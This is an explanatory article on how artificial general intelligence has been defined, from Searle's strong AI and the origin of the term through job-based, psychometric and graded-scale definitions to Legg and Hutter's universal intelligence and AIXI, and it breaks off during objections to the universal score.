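# What counts as artificial general intelligence, and whether it means building a model for any problem

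## What strong AI, narrow AI and AGI mean, and where the terms came from

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for an AI system that can deal with a very wide range of problems. Authors disagree about how wide the range must be, how well the system must perform and how anyone would test it. Much of the disagreement is about whether a general machine is one that can already do everything or one that can make what it needs for each new problem. Both kinds could handle the problems that exist today, but only the second could handle new ones that arise later.

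"Narrow AI" is the opposite of AGI. "Strong AI" is often used as a synonym for AGI, although the philosopher who introduced the phrase meant something else by it.

### Strong AI and the Chinese room

That philosopher was John Searle, who defined weak and strong AI in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Weak AI treats the computer as a powerful tool for studying the mind, because it lets researchers state precise hypotheses about thought and test them. Strong AI is the thesis that a computer with the right program really is a mind. On this view, the computer literally understands things, and its program explains how humans understand them. Searle did not object to weak AI, but he thought both of these claims for strong AI were unsupported.

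Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people infer that he didn't. Schank's program could give the same sort of answer because it held a representation of what people ordinarily know about restaurants. According to Searle, supporters of strong AI thought the program literally understood the story.

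Searle answered with a thought experiment, the Chinese room. He imagines himself alone in a room with a stack of Chinese writing he cannot read and a set of English rules for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to pass symbols back. Without his knowing it, he is receiving stories and questions about them, and returning answers as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. Since he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. One common reply is that the man is only part of a system that includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands. Searle responds that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The entire system would then be inside him, and he would understand no more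 than before. The argument has drawn many critical replies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes.

The dispute is about whether a program can have a mind, not how broad its abilities are. Schank's program answered questions about simple stories. If strong AI in Searle's sense is true, a program that limited could genuinely understand restaurants even if it couldn't add two numbers. Conversely, if the rules in the room were expanded until the man could answer any question or direct a robot through any job, he would have extremely general abilities, but by Searle's argument nothing in the room would understand Chinese. Searle accepted that machines can think. He counted the brain as a machine, and he allowed that an artefact with the brain's causal powers could think too. He denied only that a program could supply those powers by itself.

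Later writers used "strong AI" differently from Searle. According to Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using it around 2002 for roughly what people now call AGI, with "narrow AI" as its opposite. The trade press has since adopted this looser sense. Built In's *Strong AI vs. Weak AI*, for instance, gives "artificial general intelligence" as another name for strong AI and "narrow AI" as another name for weak AI. The meaning of "weak AI" has also changed, from a way of using computers to study the mind, in Searle's work, to a kind of product in the trade press.

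The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* separates the question of whether machines can think at all from the question of whether machine intelligence can approach or surpass the human level. Readers who assume that anything performing like a person must also have a mind will see little need for two terms, but those who share Searle's doubts need both.

### Narrow AI

A narrow AI system works on one task or a limited set of tasks, and must be redesigned or retrained to do others. For example, a chess program that beats every human player can't sort letters by postcode, because it can't take an address as input and its only outputs are chess moves. To make it sort mail, engineers would in effect have to build another program.

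A narrow AI program can perform well. Pennachin and Goertzel wrote in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of a book from the 2000s, that the vast bulk of the AI field was then concerned with narrow programs, such as those for chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra and theorem-proving. They granted that some of these programs were extremely successful, but objected that building them was a different project from building a general intelligence.

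### Where "AGI" came from

The earliest use of "artificial general intelligence" that Goertzel knows of is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud's main worry was that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would set off an unstable arms race. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can gain general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a human intelligence in nearly any part of industrial or military work, such as running a mine, piloting an aircraft or planning a battle. He added that such systems need not be "conscious", so the first known definition of AGI focused on whether a machine could replace a person and set aside the question at the centre of Searle's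 strong AI.

Gubrud's paper seems to have had no influence on what AI researchers called their work, and the term spread from a separate source. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on attempts to build AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel thought this too provocative because, as he later told Muehlhauser (2013) in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, narrow AI is also real AI in its own way. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but nobody sent him anything better. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

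*Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), a chapter that the AI developer Peter Voss put online in August 2002, supports this dating. The chapter used the abbreviation "AGI" throughout, and its web page announced the forthcoming book as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, which kept the old title but had Legg's phrase in the subtitle.

Sources disagree about when Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* appeared. Goertzel gave 2005 from memory. The publisher lists the hardcover for 30 November 2006 and the e-book for January 2007, with a copyright date of 2007. The publisher's record is more reliable than Goertzel's recollection, so 2007 is the better year to cite.

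Goertzel gave two reasons for not using Kurzweil's term, "strong AI". The opposite of "strong" is "weak", which seemed needlessly insulting to the builders of systems like IBM's Deep Blue, which played chess well. Searle had also already given the phrase a technical meaning. Goertzel summarised that meaning loosely, as the hypothesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind should be assumed to have one, whereas Searle was writing about whether running the right program is sufficient for having a mind. In favour of "AGI", Goertzel cited its echo of the "g factor", psychologists' name for the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He was less happy with the word "general", because every real system will be better at some problems than at others. Competence on every possible problem would be universality, a far stronger property than generality, and he did not expect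 any real-world system to have it.

Few people took up the word, and they used it to distinguish themselves from mainstream AI. According to the dblp computer-science bibliography, *Artificial General Intelligence 2007* includes chapters by Pei Wang on the logic of intelligence, Hugo de Garis on artificial brains and Jürgen Schmidhuber on self-improving programs, as well as work by Voss and the two editors. A workshop took place in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and a conference in Memphis in 2008 was the first of an annual series. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he realised at the workshop that many AI researchers had been pursuing general intelligence without admitting it, because they feared for their reputations. He also said that one of his main aims had been to make it easier to attract money and collaborators to his own projects.

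Goertzel wanted the conferences to stay neutral about method because, he said, earlier discussions of "human-level AI" had tended to tie the goal to a particular way of reaching it. This neutrality left the definition loose. Introducing a later volume on the foundations of the field, Wang and Goertzel described AGI as research that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability, one not restricted to any narrow collection of problems and able to extend to fundamentally new areas. They said the field still had to work out a precise definition. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reported that AI companies now use the term in announcements and contracts, though few people agree on what it means.

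### Having skills and acquiring them

The two earliest definitions point towards different answers to the question about the locksmith. Gubrud named the jobs that a general system must be able to take over, while Voss cared about how a system comes by its abilities. Voss defined general intelligence as the set of basic skills, tied to no subject, that lets a system acquire knowledge and skills in a wide range of subjects. He wrote that such a system is recognised by its ability to acquire skills, improve them and apply them appropriately, not by a large stock of ready-made skills. He expected that much of the effort then going into huge hand-built databases of knowledge would be wasted, because a general system could gather the knowledge for itself.

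The definitions overlap, since Gubrud's systems also had to acquire knowledge. They differ over a machine preloaded with every skill that industry and the armed forces need. It could do nearly all the work Gubrud had in mind, but Voss would ask what happens when a new kind of work appears. The model-building claim is related to Voss's idea but more exact. It holds that a system is general if it can generate an adequate model for any problem it is given. Assessing that claim requires first clarifying what "model" means.

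### Three meanings of "model"

In machine learning, a model is a large mathematical function whose internal numbers, called parameters, are set by training on data. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* uses the word in this sense when it describes the models that power self-driving cars as intelligent only within their own domains.

In the study of the mind, a model is more often a representation of a situation that includes what is in it, how the parts relate, and what will follow if something changes. A simple example is Schank's stored knowledge of restaurants, which lets a program work out that a man who storms out over a burnt hamburger has probably not eaten it.

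People also call a program a model when it solves a problem, that is, when it turns the inputs into the right outputs. Searle's room happens to keep the representation separate from the program. The people outside call one batch of Chinese symbols the "script", which is the background knowledge for the stories, and they call the English rules for handling the symbols "the program".

If a town redraws its postal districts, a machine that sorts its mail might contain a trained network that reads handwriting, a map of which streets now belong to which district, and a routine that sends each letter to a bin. Only the map is a representation of the new problem. Engineers could replace it with a list pairing every address with a bin. The list would sort the letters correctly, but it would represent almost nothing about the town and would fail on any house built later.

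Saying that a general AI "builds a model for each new problem" could mean that it trains a new network, forms a representation of how the problem works, or writes a program. Each claim calls for different evidence. A chatbot that plays an unfamiliar card game after reading the rules has trained no new network and may have written no program. If it wrote none, any model it built is a representation in its internal activity, and an observer would have to look for it there or infer it from the chatbot's play. If it did write a program, an observer could read and run it. The useful term for this debate is "task-specific model", meaning a representation or program made for one problem that predicts what happens in it or produces the actions that solve it. A large trained network that serves thousands of tasks is not a task-specific model, though it may be able to produce them.

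### Breadth and level

Breadth of ability is the range of problems that a system can handle or learn to handle, and level is how well it handles them. Deep Blue played chess at world-champion level but did nothing else. A dog has far more breadth because it can find its way around new houses, read its owner's moods and learn tricks, though it does none of these well enough for an employer to pay for them.

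Writers often merge the generality of intelligence with its degree. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, roughly, the more extensively a thing thinks, the higher people say its "level" of thinking is. In a paper for the AGI conference series, Goertzel formally defined "generality of intelligence" separately from "degree of intelligence". The distinction affects what counts as AGI. Voss treated generality as a continuum from hard-wired responses through the flexibility of a dog to human learning. His own project, which he described as work on AGI, aimed first at roughly animal-level ability and left language and abstract thought for later. Gubrud's definition requires a machine that can replace human brains at work, so a machine with a dog's abilities would not qualify, however adaptable it was.

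Making a system broader can also make it less capable at a particular task. Voss argued that, other things being equal, Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if its designers had also made it able to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose disease. He offered this as a point about efficiency and did not measure it. The argument depends on other things being equal, because a later machine with far more computing power might manage all four. But it explains why an engineer with a fixed budget and a single job would choose a narrow system.

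## Definitions that use human abilities as the standard

Many definitions of AGI compare machines with people. People are the one example of broad intelligence that nearly everyone accepts, although some researchers doubt that the human mind is truly general. Taking people as the standard lets researchers start measuring before they agree on what intelligence is. They can give the same tasks to a machine and to a sample of adults, and count how many of the adults the machine beats. They can also borrow from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, where researchers have designed such tests for a century. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that psychometrics already had a definition of general intelligence, but that most of the debate about AGI has not used it.

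Human abilities are also a practical standard because people have designed offices, tools and training courses around them, so a machine with the same abilities could take over existing work without much rebuilding. An equally clever machine with very different strengths might be much harder to use.

It is difficult to choose which people a machine should be compared with. A typical adult can follow a film, plan a trip and learn a card game, but can't also interpret X-rays, draft contracts in Finnish and audit a bank. "Human-level" could mean the level of one such adult or of all human specialists combined, which no single person could reach.

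### Definitions based on work

Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford University, proposed the employment test in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). To pass it, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. Progress toward human-level AI is measured by the fraction of these jobs that the programs can do acceptably.

OpenAI's 2018 charter uses a similar idea, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Both definitions measure something that matters outside AI research, because machines that could do most paid work would change society a great deal, whether or not anyone thought they were intelligent. But the charter has no rule for deciding when machines have met its definition. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that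 it doesn't specify the occupations, the quality of the work, the supervision, the cost or the time.

"Most work" could mean most occupations, most hours or most of the wage bill. If desk jobs made up 40 per cent of an economy's jobs and earned 60 per cent of its wages, a system that could do only desk jobs would do most of the work measured by wages but less than half measured by jobs. It is also unclear whether physical work counts. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, note that the charter's wording might imply robots, but that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests that it did not intend to include them. The list of jobs also changes over time, because people move to other work once machines do a job cheaply. A system that could do most of the jobs of 2018 might not be able to do most of the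 jobs of 2030. Some forecasters avoid this problem by asking when AI could do more than 90 per cent of the roles that existed in 2025.

"Outperform humans" is just as loose. Morris and colleagues think OpenAI's threshold best fits a system performing as well as the top 1 per cent of skilled adults. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe their definition as similar to the charter's, but it requires only work at or above human level. A system that kept accounts as well as the average accountant might meet the RAND standard for that job but would fall far short of the top 1 per cent.

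A machine that drafts contracts as well as a lawyer but costs ten times as much to run has the ability to do the job, yet no firm would use it. The charter doesn't mention cost, but surveys of AI researchers often ask when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that beat humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which Sarma and colleagues take to require deployment as well as ability, it was 2116. Both forecasts are now old, but they came from the same community of experts at the same time, and changing the question moved the median by 69 years.

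Morris and colleagues object to tying AGI to economic value, because a machine creates value only when someone uses it. Law, ethics or public opinion might keep a capable system out of a hospital for years. Conversely, Aguilera Briones argues that a system can displace workers because it is cheap and works on a huge scale, without matching their mental abilities.

The plural "systems" may be the most important word in the charter for the question of how a general system gets its abilities. Ten thousand narrow programs, each built for one occupation, could together outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Nilsson argued against reaching the goal this way and wanted researchers to build educable systems, which would start with basic abilities and could learn or be taught any of the thousands of jobs people do. But his test counts the jobs that machines can do, so an educable system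 and a large enough collection of narrow programs would get the same score.

### Graded scales

Morris and colleagues replaced the single threshold for AGI with a grid that rates systems on performance, measured against people, and generality, or breadth. Above the lowest performance level, they compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare its written English with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. They filled in the grid with examples from 2023.

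| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None yet |
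| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

An AI must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to be rated at that level as a general system. In September 2023, the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right. Morris and colleagues therefore called them "Emerging AGI". The ratings are now three years old, and chatbots have since become far better at mathematics in particular.

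They thought "Competent AGI" came closest to what most earlier authors had meant by AGI. This standard is demanding because a Competent AGI would need to match specialists on most tasks, and the specialists differ from task to task. A person who argues cases as well as the median barrister probably can't read X-rays as well as the median radiologist. The paper grants that individual humans are generally intelligent even though their abilities are uneven.

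The grid isn't yet a test, because Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks should count, what share of them a system must pass and whether any are compulsory. They expect the share to be very high, though below 100 per cent. Since nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do, they want testers to keep adding tasks. They count physical tasks as adding to a system's generality but don't require them. They judge a system by what it can do under test, even if nobody has deployed it.

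Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, accept the grid as a starting point but insist that generality comes in degrees and isn't a yes-or-no property. The grid has only two columns, "narrow" and "general". AlphaGo and a self-driving car both belong under "narrow", although the car has to plan routes, avoid obstacles and obey traffic rules while AlphaGo only plays Go. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose six steps instead:

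- G.0: no ability to do a task in any domain.
- G.1: one task, with no transfer even to closely related ones. AlphaGo is here.
- G.2: a set of closely related tasks. Waymo's driverless cars are here.
- G.3: several domains that call on different mental abilities. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic, are both here.
- G.4: the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: every human cognitive task.

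Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection is fair to the grid but less so to the definition behind it. Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which can be wider or narrower, but they divide that range into only two categories and don't say where the boundary falls. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use more categories, but their boundaries are also hard to place. Whether a system covers the majority of domains depends on whether law, medicine and accountancy count as three domains or as one, professional knowledge. Their scale also has no percentiles, so two examiners could watch a system do the same work and disagree about whether it "operates successfully" in a domain.

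### Psychometric definitions

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers the most detailed human standard. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the breadth and level of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. The standard is explicitly one such adult, not the combined knowledge of all educated people. The definition leaves out economic value because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

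To make the definition measurable, Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into a hierarchy of broad and narrow ones. Psychologists built the theory with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. Tests in the same group probably draw on a shared ability. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists sixteen broad abilities from one version of the theory, including smell, touch and physical coordination. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the physical ones and arranged the rest into ten abilities worth 10 points each, so a score of 100 per cent means AGI.

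Each ability has parts worth a fixed number of points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to feedback. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, and a human grader uses the best tests available at the time to decide whether a system can do them. Two graders can therefore arrive at different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues defend this approach on the grounds that automatic tests usually cover an ability badly, and that companies sometimes train their models on questions very similar to those in the test.

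The paper scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
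| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Nearly two thirds of GPT-5's 30-point gain came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. It gained nothing in long-term memory storage. The tasks in that area include naming a person the system met a day earlier and summarising the ending of a novel the user showed it then.

No model later than GPT-5 appears to have an official score. The website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition gives totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still uses the original paper's numbers. The 57 per cent figure is for a model from 2025, so it is a poor guide to AI in late 2026. Some papers, including *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), give 58 per cent for GPT-5 because they use the total from before a small revision.

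Most of the published criticism is about the averaging. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90 per cent on speed and nothing on long-term memory storage still gets 9 points for speed. Reynolds doubts that a system that can't retain anything new between sessions should be called generally intelligent, whatever its other scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* also proposes replacing the simple average. Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They compare a mind to an engine that can't run better than its weakest part, warn that the total could mislead, and recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

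The choice of abilities also affects the total. The sixteen-ability list has a single entry for long-term storage and retrieval, where Hendrycks and colleagues have two. If they had merged the two, scored the merged ability as the average of the two scores and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61 per cent, a small increase of four points without any change to the model.

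A deeper problem is that psychologists designed and checked these tests on people. People with large vocabularies tend to reason well, so a vocabulary test also gives some indication of their reasoning. A language model can have an enormous vocabulary from training on much of the internet, whether or not it reasons well. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce the risk of inferring one ability from another by testing many narrow abilities separately. Even so, as Aguilera Briones argues, showing that a test works on humans doesn't establish that it measures the same property in a machine.

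It isn't clear how well people would do, either. Sample questions in the paper cover the shape of the sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and an integral from a calculus course. Many well-educated adults would miss at least one of them. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100 per cent represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, which is a much higher standard than "well-educated" usually implies.

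Google DeepMind tried to improve the human comparison in a follow-up to its levels, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier efforts cover too little of human thought and lack solid comparisons with people. They list ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks, instructions and tools to a machine and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of people the machine outperforms. This is still a proposal, and the paper profiles only hypothetical systems. Good tests exist for problem solving and general knowledge, but there are large gaps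 for attention, metacognition, learning and social cognition.

### Two systems with the same average

The definitions can disagree sharply about the same machine. A system that scores 90 per cent on each of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues chose has the same total, 90, as a system that scores 100 per cent on nine of them and 0 on long-term memory storage. The first falls slightly short of the standard at everything, while the second is excellent within a single conversation but remembers none of it the next day.

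To apply the other definitions, we assume that full marks on an ability match the performance of the median skilled adult, that a score of 90 per cent falls just below that level, and that the same pattern holds for other lists of faculties and tasks.

| Definition | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 90 per cent, not yet AGI | 90 per cent, not yet AGI |
| Morris and colleagues | Emerging AGI, because it is below the median on every task | Competent AGI, unless learning is compulsory |
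| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | G.5, if 90 per cent counts as success | G.4 |
| Burnell and colleagues | Significant weaknesses, in all ten faculties | Significant weaknesses, in at least one faculty |
| Employment test | Passes for many jobs, if employers accept slightly weaker work | Passes for jobs that need no memory of earlier days |
| OpenAI's charter | Probably fails, because it doesn't outperform the typical worker | Probably fails, because so much work carries over from one day to the next |

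The levels rank B above A, while the six-step scale reverses the order. The ranking under the levels depends heavily on where the median falls, since A would also be a Competent AGI if 90 per cent were enough to reach it. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, also separates the two systems. It gives A 90 per cent and B zero, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. That seems too low for B, which could still do a great deal of useful work, but the simple average doesn't reflect B's zero as a weakness at all.

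An engineer might try to repair B by having it save notes to a file and read them back each morning. Whether this would raise B's score depends on who designs the test. Hendrycks and colleagues are suspicious of such workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". Their example is loading piles of old documents into a model's working memory because it has no long-term memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole product, including its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. They admit that the intelligence they measure would then depend, awkwardly, on the harness (the software around a model that sets its memory, tools and interface), as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

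### Credit for learning

These definitions are mostly based on what a system can do when it is tested. If two programs play a card game equally well, an examiner who compares their play with that of human players will give both the same mark, even if one practised on millions of deals and the other read the rules five minutes earlier.

Under definitions based on work, learning counts only indirectly, because a machine that took a job would have to learn the firm's software, customers and habits, as a new employee does. An examiner could see whether it was able to learn these things by watching it for several months, but not by setting it a day's worth of typical tasks.

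Morris and colleagues go further and describe general systems as able to learn new skills. They reason that developers can't prepare a system in advance for every possible use. Their plan to keep adding tasks would help test this ability, because a developer can't train a system on a task that nobody has invented yet. But Morris and colleagues haven't decided whether a system must pass the learning tasks or could make up for failing them by doing well on other tasks, and system B's rating depends on that decision.

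In the scoring scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, 11 of the 100 points reward learning most directly. Ten are for long-term memory storage, and one is for adaptation, which means working out an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 got none of the 11, though it got 2 of the 4 points for induction, which also involves finding an unfamiliar rule. Most of the storage tasks test whether a system remembers a story, a shopping list or an instruction. A system that remembered every conversation perfectly could therefore get most of the storage points even if it couldn't learn a new card game from its rules. A system that mastered the game but forgot it overnight could lose all ten storage points.

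Burnell and colleagues list learning as its own faculty, separate from memory. It includes forming concepts, learning from rewards, copying others and improving a skill through practice. They report a separate score for each faculty, so a high score in another faculty can't hide a low one for learning. They note that many current systems learn only during training or from the current conversation, and they want systems to retain what they learn.

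An older definition puts learning first while keeping people as the standard. In *The Technological Singularity* (2015), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan described AGI as AI that isn't specialised for particular tasks but can learn to perform as broad a range of them as a human. On this definition, a machine that starts out knowing no card games could still qualify if it can learn about as wide a range of tasks as a person can, including card games.

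## Definitions based on reaching goals or adapting in any environment

Shanahan's definition takes learning into account, but it still uses humans as the standard for how much a machine must be able to learn. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a single scale for humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, defined without reference to people. Shane Legg had suggested the name "AGI", and Marcus Hutter had already worked out a mathematical theory of an ideal learning agent.

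They gave several reasons for dropping the human standard. An IQ score compares a person with other people, which is of little use for machines whose performance can differ by orders of magnitude and changes as technology advances. Human tests can also mislead when given to machines, since a program built only for IQ questions could score respectably and still be nearly useless for anything else. Researchers who test animals have a similar problem. Rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than with their other senses, so a purely visual test would underrate them.

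Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, says a definition should stay close to the word's common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be simple. He thinks definitions tied to specifically human features don't match common usage, because people talk sensibly about the intelligence of animals and even extraterrestrials. He compares the mistake to confusing "to fly" with "to fly as a bird", which would lead engineers to reject good aircraft. But he also thinks a definition is unacceptable if it doesn't fit an ordinary human being.

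### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter start by informally defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever it interacts with, such as a game or a maze. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action. The reward replaces spoken instructions, much as treats do when a trainer teaches a dog a trick.

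In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins both coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after several rounds and change its guess.

The formal score adds up an agent's success in every environment that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

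- π (pi) is the agent, written as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and earlier actions.
- μ (mu) is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
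- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed general-purpose computer, the reference machine.
- 2 to the power of −K(μ) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Σ means "add up over all environments", and Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A record of a trillion coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of around a trillion bits, because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it.

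The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests already depend on it. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. Examiners mark 10 as correct because it follows from the simpler rule. However, a complex environment can be very easy, for example if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

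### Two agents in three environments

Suppose only three environments exist. The first rewards the agent for pressing the left of two buttons, the second rewards it for alternating between them, and the third is a board game. The complexities below are unrealistically low to keep the arithmetic simple. The specialist is a program built for the board game, and the learner keeps statistics on which actions have earned rewards in the past.

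| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's expected reward | Learner's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left button | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Alternating buttons | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Board game | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The specialist's score is 0.4/8 + 0.4/32 + 1.0/1,024, or about 0.063. The learner's is 0.9/8 + 0.7/32 + 0.1/1,024, or about 0.134. A simple average of the rewards would put the specialist slightly ahead, by 0.60 to 0.57, but with the weights the learner scores more than twice as high. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program, because Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns outside chess.

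The learner gets 0.9 rather than 1.0 in the first environment because it loses some reward while finding out which button gives it. The score therefore depends on how fast an agent learns as well as what it can eventually do.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score uses Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The method considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives each one a weight that halves with every additional bit of length. It predicts the next item by adding up the weights of the programs that produce each possible item.

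For the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, suppose the shortest program for "add 2" is 10 bits long and the shortest for the longer formula is 30 bits. Both fit the data, but the first has 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much weight, so 10 is strongly favoured as the next number. If the next number is 58 instead, "add 2" is ruled out, and all the weight goes to the longer formula and any other programs that predicted 58. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that when a computable rule without randomness generates the sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most proportional to the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity.

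Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, extends this method from predicting to acting. It starts with a weighted list of all computable environments. After each observation, it multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave the observation, then rescales the weights. It then calculates the average future reward of each possible action across the whole list and takes the action with the highest average. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, but researchers still use it as a theoretical limit. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts it at the far end of a continuous scale that runs through AGI and superintelligence.

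AIXI never has to build a model, because it starts with one for every problem that a computer can represent. It still has to learn which problem it is facing. When the town in the earlier example redraws its postal districts, engineers must give the sorting machine a new map. AIXI would have had that map on its list from the beginning, along with every other possible map, and it would give that map more weight after a few letters were delivered correctly.

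The universal score doesn't distinguish between an agent that works out a solution and one that has it stored in advance. Leike and Hutter proved that an agent that only looks up answers can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, given a large enough table of AIXI's first actions. Legg and Hutter had already said that they didn't care whether an agent used a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it could solve a huge range of problems.

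### Three objections to the universal score

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so an environment's complexity depends on the choice of reference machine. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates from one machine to the other. A few bits hardly matter when measuring the complexity of a long file, but they can greatly affect the universal score, because seven bits change a weight by a factor of 128. Suppose another reference machine has the board game built in, so the game has a complexity of 3 bits and the left-button environment has 10. The specialist now scores about 0.138 and the learner 0.035, so changing the machine alone has reversed their ranking.

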